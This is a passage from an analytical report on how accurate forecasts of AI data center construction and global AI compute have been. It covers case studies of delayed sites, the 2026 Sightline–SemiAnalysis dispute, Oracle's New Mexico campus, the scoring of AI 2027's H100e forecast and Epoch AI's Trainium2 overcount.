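The two methods can give different dates for the same site. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* described advanced earthworks at OpenAI's planned New Mexico site as consistent with completion in 2028, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power there until 2029 because the gas pipeline lacked approval. Analysts studying images of a busy construction site can easily overlook an unbuilt pipeline.

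### Learning from similar projects

Builders' schedules tend to be optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. People think through the steps of their own project and give too little weight to how long similar projects took. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5 percent of some 16,000 projects met both their budget and schedule. Those projects ranged from dams to computer systems, so the percentage does not apply directly to data centers.

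Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects and starts from the distribution of how long they took, instead of from the builder's plan. The forecaster then makes only limited adjustments, and only where there is good evidence that the new project differs from the others.

The hypothetical hyperscaler promised to open its site within 14 months of clearing the land. Only one of the six sites in the table of building times was that fast, and that one already had a building. The median was 23 months, which would put the opening in October 2026 instead of December 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could not have used these sites because none was running yet, but someone assessing a similar promise today could.

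Six sites are a weak basis for a forecast. The middle two took 16 and 30 months, so adding a seventh site could move the median as low as 16 months or as high as 30, depending on how long that site took. The sample also includes only sites that opened, which leaves out projects that developers abandoned. Future sites could be faster because of prefabricated parts, or slower because of longer waits for turbines.

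Earlier buildings on the same site are a better comparison, because they usually share a design, a builder and a local government. At New Carlisle, Buildings 1 to 16 took 22 months to go from visible foundations to operation. Epoch AI saw Buildings 19 to 32 at a similar stage in May 2026, so it expects them to be running in March 2028.

Small errors in these comparisons carry over to the forecast. At Abilene, Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 started running seven months later, in April, and so estimated that Building 8 would start in early November. But Epoch AI's own timeline lists May 23 as Building 3's start date, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to mid-November.

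Such a comparison also fails if the new buildings depend on something the old ones did not. At Prometheus, six finished tents may stand idle until the third quarter of 2028 because their power plant won't be ready sooner, however quickly Meta put up the earlier tents.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

An essay by Epoch AI estimates the lead time for AI companies to obtain computing power at different levels of investment. Each level is a company's total investment in computing.

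| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

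Customers can reserve hundreds of GPUs from cloud companies within days, but a million GPUs would have to be made first. Each large increase in scale therefore adds a slower step. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power, though in the same essay it also implies a figure of eight months and considers four months plausible.

The essay argues that this will slow the growth of computing power, because investors will want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next. The trend at the time implied that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves that to about 2035, because the extra waiting adds up over successive expansions.

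But investors don't always wait. Companies can begin several sites at once, start permits before they have funding and order equipment before they know how the last site performed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which shows that longer lead times had not yet stopped the largest sites from growing quickly. This doesn't refute the essay, because companies began many of the record-setting sites in 2024 or earlier and the essay was mainly about a laboratory's total stock of computing power.

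The building times above give little support for a simple rule based on size. New Carlisle opened with 398 megawatts of IT power after 16 months, while Fairwater Atlanta opened with 321 megawatts after 30 months. For sites of this size, the source of electricity, the design and the builder seem to matter more than capacity.

xAI's two Memphis sites do fit the rule. The company built the first stage of Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The first stage of Colossus 2 had 2.8 times as much computing power and took 233 days from the start of land clearing. At that rate a tenfold increase would add about eight months. Two sites are far too few to confirm the estimate, particularly since neither started with an empty field.

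### Local opposition

Local opponents can delay a project by challenging its permits, demanding hearings or persuading officials to refuse a route for a pipeline or power line. The effect on a forecast depends mainly on which approvals the developer still needs. A temporary ban on new construction permits may stop a campus that is still being planned, but it usually won't affect a building that already has its permits, roof and power supply.

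Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition to data centers had hardly changed the outlook for 2026. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause construction by April, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted pauses, but none of those counties had any data centers. The governor of Maine, where less than 5 megawatts was planned, vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Knuhtsen and colleagues say opponents rarely stop a well-funded project completely but can delay it by months.

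Their article appeared in June 2026, so it could not account for any local ballot measures on data centers that November. A vote to restrict construction should have little effect on buildings due to open within a few months, but it is a good reason to lower the estimated chances of projects that still need local approval. Most of those projects would not have opened before 2028 anyway.

A forecaster has to decide whether opposition will cancel a project, delay it or move it. Developers often withdraw a proposal before an official vote and try again somewhere with less opposition. The move may not reduce national data center capacity in the long run, but the developer has to repeat much of the work on land, permits and power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists political opposition among the risks to OpenAI's sites, citing a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, and resistance to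 a site in Michigan.

A single expected date can hide this kind of risk. Suppose a project has a 75 percent chance of opening on schedule and a 25 percent chance that a lawsuit will delay it by a year. The most likely delay is zero, but the average is three months. A forecast for one site is more useful if it gives both possible dates. For a hundred such sites, the average gives a reasonable estimate of the total delay, unless one court ruling or state law could affect many sites at once.

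## How accurate have predictions of AI infrastructure been?

Predictions about AI infrastructure have missed in both directions. Builders have often opened data centers months late, while financial analysts have repeatedly underestimated hyperscalers' spending by a wide margin. One widely read forecast of the world's total AI compute was within about 10 percent for 2025, but only when compared with chips sold.

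### Promised and actual dates

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe two late projects in detail, in New Jersey and Texas. The Information and Epoch AI give targets with specific dates for two of the largest AI campuses. The table compares these projects with xAI's first Memphis site and adds two predictions that nobody can score yet.

| Site | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Two years to build | Built in 122 days | Early |
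| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW in mid-December | Late |
| Core Scientific, Denton and other sites | 250 MW for CoreWeave by the end of 2025 | Several Denton buildings had no chillers in late October | Late |
| Project Rainier, Amazon | 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 | About 714,000 in Indiana, or 1 million with Mississippi | Depends on the sites counted |
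| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September | Late |
| CoreWeave, all sites | 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 | Just over 1 GW in May | Open |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Delivery in the first half of 2027 | Gas pipeline still lacked approval in June 2026 | Open |

The New Jersey campus belongs to Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 DataOne promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. It planned to finish the first 50-megawatt building in four months with prefabricated parts.

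The shell went up very quickly, but installing the power and cooling equipment took much longer. An executive on the project blamed late suppliers for stretching the four months to six. In September the same executive said the whole building was about to be delivered, but satellite images showed chillers for only half of it, and workers were still installing the other half on December 15. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months. DataOne missed its date mostly because the date was so ambitious, since Knuhtsen and colleagues consider even 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry.

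Core Scientific, a developer, houses CoreWeave's chips at several sites, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it expected to begin handing over space by mid-2025. After it ran into permitting problems and had to redesign its infrastructure because Nvidia had changed the GB200, its new target was 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. By summer it was also blaming weather and construction for delays. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings at Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis says it warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results that November.

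Denton is the clearest case of a missed construction date lengthening the deployment lag. On its November call, CoreWeave blamed one late developer for a $2.8 billion rise in infrastructure not yet in service, so the company had already bought at least some of the equipment. There is no such evidence for New Jersey, where the lag may not have changed if Nebius postponed its chip purchases when the building was delayed.

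Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered 618 megawatts at Abilene. That matches Epoch AI's figures for the IT power of six buildings, whereas the 1.2 gigawatts promised is for the whole facility. At the site's usual ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, Oracle had delivered about 865 megawatts of facility power, or 72 percent of the target. If the last building started in November, as Epoch AI estimates, the campus took about 30 months from land clearing instead of 25.

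Two other events at Abilene are easy to mistake for construction delays. PowerStack's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026) reports that winter weather damaged the liquid cooling in January and took the data centers offline for a few days. The outage reduced the availability of chips already running. OpenAI and Oracle also dropped a plan to expand the site to 2 gigawatts, but this did not affect whether the first 1.2 gigawatts arrived on time.

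Amazon's target for Project Rainier, the group of data centers it built for Anthropic, is harder to score. Epoch AI lists the plan for 1 million Trainium2 chips under the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon confirmed "nearly" 500,000 by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 714,000 in late December (range 500,000 to 1 million). A second Rainier campus, in Mississippi, had about 320,000 more. Amazon roughly met the target if it covered both campuses, but probably fell short by more than a quarter if it covered only Indiana.

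Colossus 1 was ready more than a year and a half earlier than forecast, but xAI was converting an existing warehouse. A two-year forecast for a new building would have been too long for that job even at an ordinary pace of work.

These cases can't be averaged to find a typical delay, because Knuhtsen and colleagues chose the first two to explain how delays happen, and Colossus 1 is famous for being quick. New Jersey's first building took about 2.6 times as long as planned, Abilene about 1.2 times and Colossus 1 about 0.17 times. The average is 1.3 with Colossus 1 and 1.9 without it, so the result depends largely on which cases are chosen.

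A better guide is the share of all scheduled projects that were late. Wang's *Data center outlook* (2026), a report for the market research firm Sightline Climate, found that 26 percent of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and another 10 percent of projects pushed back their opening dates. These percentages can't be added, because the first is a share of capacity and the second a share of projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) gives the 26 percent as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity.

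On either reading, most of what Sightline expected in 2025 was not delayed. But neither source gives the average length of the delays. Someone estimating the deployment lag would need that figure, because a hundred chips that wait a year for a building add much more to the lag than a hundred that wait a month.

Latitude Media also reports that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, and DataOne fits that pattern. But QTS, an experienced developer that is unusual in publishing the status of its projects, has also missed deadlines. It had announced nearly 5 gigawatts since January 2024, and about a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026 despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

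### The dispute over 2026

The largest public disagreement about data center forecasts began with the same report. On February 24, 2026, Wang wrote that developers worldwide planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of capacity that year, across roughly 140 projects. Only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 had been announced but showed no visible progress, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang concluded that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50 percent of the total were delayed.

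If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts slipped, 8 to 11 gigawatts would still open, enough for a record year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts in 2025, itself a record, and that Wang expected 2026 to surpass it.

The claim became stronger as it spread. On the day the report came out, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centers would be late "or may never be built at all." On April 1, Bloomberg published a version for the United States alone, which Futurism (2026) summarized as half of the country's 2026 data centers facing "delays or outright cancellations". Futurism added that projects not yet under construction would probably be canceled. Sightline's own data did not support that prediction. Sightline had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude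 Media, and Wang considered delays normal.

The numbers also shifted. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures as 12 gigawatts expected in the United States, with around a third, or about 4 gigawatts, under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues give about 5 gigawatts out of 12, which may combine a world figure with an American one, because 5 gigawatts was Sightline's February figure for the whole world. The two versions are still close, since most of that 5 gigawatts was in the United States.

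Knuhtsen and colleagues published SemiAnalysis' reply on June 18. They first object that Sightline's list is badly incomplete. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, not counting what other developers were building for them.

They also argue that most of the supposedly delayed capacity was never likely to open in 2026. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open that year, but satellite images showed no physical progress. In June 2025 APR Energy proposed a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026, but it was still looking for a developer and a customer. SemiAnalysis would not have included either project in its 2026 forecast, so delays to them could not make that forecast wrong.

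The first objection is probably right, though the comparison behind it is not quite fair. Sightline's 5 gigawatts included only capacity due in 2026 that was already under construction. A hyperscaler's sites also include capacity due in 2027 or later, so more than 5 gigawatts could be under construction even if Sightline's figure was correct.

Sightline's own arithmetic is better evidence that its count was too low. For 8 to 11 gigawatts to open in 2026, 3 to 6 gigawatts would have to come from projects with no visible construction in February. Few of those could finish by December if building takes 12 to 18 months. Either Sightline had missed a lot of construction, or it should have predicted that about 70 percent of the pipeline would be late. Its list also covers only projects of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, so it would leave out a data center announced in 2023 and finished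 in 2026.

Other analysts' totals differ so much that the analysts are evidently counting different things. The Register reported in June that the investment bank Jefferies had found 24 gigawatts scheduled for the United States in 2026, with 12 under construction. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* forecasts that the country will add 21 gigawatts that year.

| Source | Area | Expected in 2026 | Under construction |
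|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | World | 16 GW | About 5 GW |
| Bloomberg, using Sightline's data | United States | 12 GW | About 4 GW |
| Jefferies | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | United States | 21 GW | No comparable figure |

Jefferies found far more construction than Sightline had, which suggests that SemiAnalysis was right about the missing projects. But it also found that half of the scheduled capacity was not under construction by June, which is close to the headline that SemiAnalysis disputed. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs likewise expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. It still forecast that American data centers' power demand would grow from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027.

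Sightline and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Sightline predicted what share of a list of announced projects would be late, while SemiAnalysis predicted how much capacity would open. Both predictions would come true if half the projects on Sightline's list slipped and 21 gigawatts opened in the United States. Estimating when chips will have a place to run requires a capacity forecast like SemiAnalysis's, though Sightline's is more useful for judging how far to trust companies' announcements.

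Knuhtsen and colleagues blame many of the bad forecasts on AI coding tools, which can turn press releases into a data set without any checks. That may be true of some forecasts, but Wang describes Sightline's method as combining automated data collection with analysts' judgment. SemiAnalysis also uses AI agents to search public records, and the two firms differ more in what they include than in their use of AI.

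Sightline does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. It appears to have changed its name to Currence around this time, and others kept citing its numbers. Four days after SemiAnalysis' article, Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cited Currence for the claim that perhaps half of the year's projects would be late. In late July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeated the February figures of 777 projects, 16 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. Five months of construction should have changed at least the amount under construction.

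### Why a stable forecast may still be wrong

SemiAnalysis cites the stability of its own forecasts as evidence that the alarm was misplaced. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers in North America would have built for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent, and its forecast for buildings that developers rent out changed by less than 5 percent.

This shows that SemiAnalysis learned little in those months that changed its mind about the totals, not that the totals were right. A forecast can also stay stable because the forecaster ignores new information. A forecaster who predicts 20 gigawatts in December and 20.2 gigawatts in June has revised the forecast by 1 percent, but if only 16 gigawatts opens, the June forecast was 26 percent too high.

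A steady total can also hide large changes in the forecasts for individual sites. If SemiAnalysis moved one 300-megawatt building from 2026 to 2027 and another from 2027 to 2026, its total for 2026 would stay the same, but the forecast of when a cloud company could use chips it had ordered for the first building would change.

The forecast's stability is some evidence that SemiAnalysis did not rely on the speculative projects that fill other lists, because it would probably have had to cut its forecast as those projects' dates approached. But many construction problems appear only near the end. In New Jersey, the shell went up on schedule but the chillers delayed the project, so an analyst tracking only the shell would have had little reason to revise the date until late in the project.

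The successes that Knuhtsen and colleagues list need the same care. They spotted Core Scientific's delay before CoreWeave reported its results, which was a real success because the outcome was uncertain and soon became known. They also say they "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June, before the outcome was known. Their prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance, and both could still prove wrong, since CoreWeave had only just passed 1 gigawatt in May.

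A full count of 2026 openings isn't possible until the year is over, and even then the counts may disagree, as they did for 2025. According to New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026), Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts worldwide for 2025, while Jefferies counted 8.9. The Jefferies figure is about 50% higher.

The partial figures for 2026 do not settle the matter. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the property company CBRE's primary markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of the year and that vacancy fell to 1.4 percent. The capacity figure is a total that includes space built in earlier years. Vacancy would be this low if construction were late, but also if demand were growing very fast.

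Individual sites give a lower limit on how much capacity was added. According to Epoch AI, Abilene grew from 206 to 618 megawatts of IT power between March and September, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site opened in April with 369 megawatts. Including cooling and other loads, the two sites added about 1 gigawatt. That is a fifth of the capacity Sightline had counted as under construction worldwide, so Sightline's figure looks low, but two sites are too few to check SemiAnalysis' figure of 21 gigawatts.

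### An open case in New Mexico

Oracle and SemiAnalysis disagree by about two years on when a campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will be ready. On June 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis does not expect the site to have power until 2029.

The campus is supposed to make its own electricity from gas. Oracle first planned to use two separate groups of turbines. The requested emissions for each group were just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the groups could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine plan and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

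But fuel cells also need gas, and the site depends on a single new pipeline. In March the state refused to let it cross state land. Staff at the federal energy regulator then objected that the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. The pipeline company missed the deadline to fix this, and on May 15 the regulator opened a full review, including a study of other routes. Under the contract, gas was due to flow by August 15, 2026.

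SemiAnalysis has the more detailed argument, and Oracle would need either an unusually fast approval or another source of power to meet its own date. But it is too early to count SemiAnalysis's prediction of 2029 as correct. It will have been wrong if Oracle delivers working buildings by June 30, 2027. Missing that deadline would make Oracle's guidance wrong without proving SemiAnalysis right, because the site could still open in 2028, the year that Epoch AI considered consistent with the earthworks.

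The wording could matter as well, because Oracle's date is for delivery to a customer and SemiAnalysis' is for first power. Oracle might hand over one building that runs on temporary generators and leave the rest until the pipeline is finished. A fair scorer would have to decide in advance whether such a partial handover counts.

### Scoring AI 2027's compute forecast

Forecasts of world totals avoid some of these problems, because a late building can offset an early one elsewhere. In April 2025, Dean forecast in the supplement to *AI 2027* that 18 million H100e would be available at the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that vendors had sold about 20 million. How accurate the forecast was depends heavily on which of Epoch AI's totals is the right comparison.

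| Compared with | Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 million H100e | 10% too low |
| Working chips, one-quarter lag | 16 million H100e | 12% too high |
| Working chips, two-quarter lag | 12 million H100e | 50% too high |

Dean's and Epoch AI's units match closely enough to compare. Dean measures chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100, that is 1,979 trillion times 8, or about 15,800 trillion, which Dean uses for the conversion. Epoch AI starts from the same 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

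Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. Epoch AI counts some of these, such as Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia2, which each have roughly a fifth of an H100's performance. Even the high estimate of 1 million of these Amazon chips would add only 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the world total.

The number of chips sold is the fairest comparison, since Dean's figures are consistent only if "available" means produced. On that basis the forecast was good, though slightly less so than the 10 percent error suggests. Dean estimated that 10 million H100e already existed when the forecast appeared, so only the other 8 million had to be predicted. Epoch AI's totals rose by about 10.4 million between March and December, so Dean's forecast of the increase was about 23 percent too low. Dean expected the total to grow 2.25-fold a year, but it roughly tripled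 in 2025.

Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than the forecast for the total. The table compares them with increases calculated from Epoch AI's later estimates. Epoch AI's figure for xAI covers only working chips and includes any that xAI already had at the start of the year.

| | Dean's forecast increase in 2025 | Increase implied by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 million H100e | 3.6 million H100e |
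| Meta | 1.6 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| xAI | 1.3 million H100e | Under 0.64 million H100e |

Dean underestimated Google's computing power by more than a third and predicted at least twice as much for xAI as it appears to have installed. Uninstalled chips could explain part of the xAI error, but could explain all of it only if xAI had at least as many chips in storage as it had running. The errors partly canceled out in the world total, so a forecast can predict the total well even when it is wrong about a particular laboratory.

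The total used to judge Dean's forecast is also uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million of the faster Blackwell chips, the latter 15 percent below his figure. Taking Huang's figures literally would add about 850,000 H100e to the total, and Dean's forecast would then have been about 14 percent too low instead of 10. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper, slower Blackwell variants might explain some of the gap, in which case the correction would be smaller.

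Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI suggested that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold during the year, which would bring total chip sales to between 40 and 60 million H100e. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year from about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, vendors will have sold a total of about 49 million by the end of December. Dean's figure would then be about 18 percent too low.

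Current evidence is consistent with such growth. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, half of what all vendors sold in the last quarter of 2025. Forty million now looks like the low end for chips sold.

Compared with working compute, the same forecast could look accurate or too high. Two- to threefold growth implies 34 to 46 million working H100e with a one-quarter lag, and 28 to 35 million with a two-quarter lag. Dean's 40 million is in the middle of the first range and above the second. Whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on what "available" means and, if it means working, on how long the lag is.

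### How Epoch AI overcounted Trainium2

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. The difference was about 730,000 H100e of computing power, more than SpaceXAI had working in total.

This was an estimate of the recent past rather than a prediction. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many Trainium2 chips were at the two Rainier campuses, and then had to work out how many were elsewhere.

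It did so in two steps. It assumed that the Rainier campuses held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, because SemiAnalysis had estimated that about 15 percent of Anthropic's capacity predated them. It also guessed that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. The calculation is:

*all Trainium2 chips = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)*

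With about 1.03 million chips at Rainier, the low ends of both ranges give a total of 2.5 million chips, the same as Epoch AI's January estimate. The high ends give 1.35 million, close to Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. Epoch AI's model, which draws both shares at random from their ranges, gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure was therefore possible on Epoch AI's assumptions, but near the bottom of the 90 percent range.

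The error most likely came from the guess about chips that nobody could see. If the Rainier estimate is right, the two campuses held about 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, and Amazon had far fewer elsewhere than Epoch AI had supposed. The Rainier estimate has a wide range and could also have been too high, but it would have to be nearly 80 percent too high to explain the whole error.

The cruder method of adding Morgan Stanley's forecast of 2025 production to the number of chips made in 2024 would have been more accurate, giving about 1.4 million. Some luck was involved, and Epoch AI itself considered the Morgan Stanley figure quite uncertain.

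After Amazon disclosed the number, Epoch AI replaced its estimate and published the old one beside the new figure. Readers could easily conclude that Epoch AI is less reliable than a firm that lists only its successes, when Epoch AI may only be more open.

An error like this can also look like a change in the deployment lag. Suppose, unrealistically, that every working Trainium2 chip was at the two Rainier campuses, which had 1.03 million working at the end of December. An analyst who believed Amazon had received 2.5 million chips, on the same rough delivery pattern that Epoch AI uses for the 1.4 million, would match the working chips to all deliveries up to late April and infer a lag of about eight months. With 1.4 million chips, the same calculation gives mid-September and a lag of about three and a half months. The extra four and a half months come entirely from the mistaken count.
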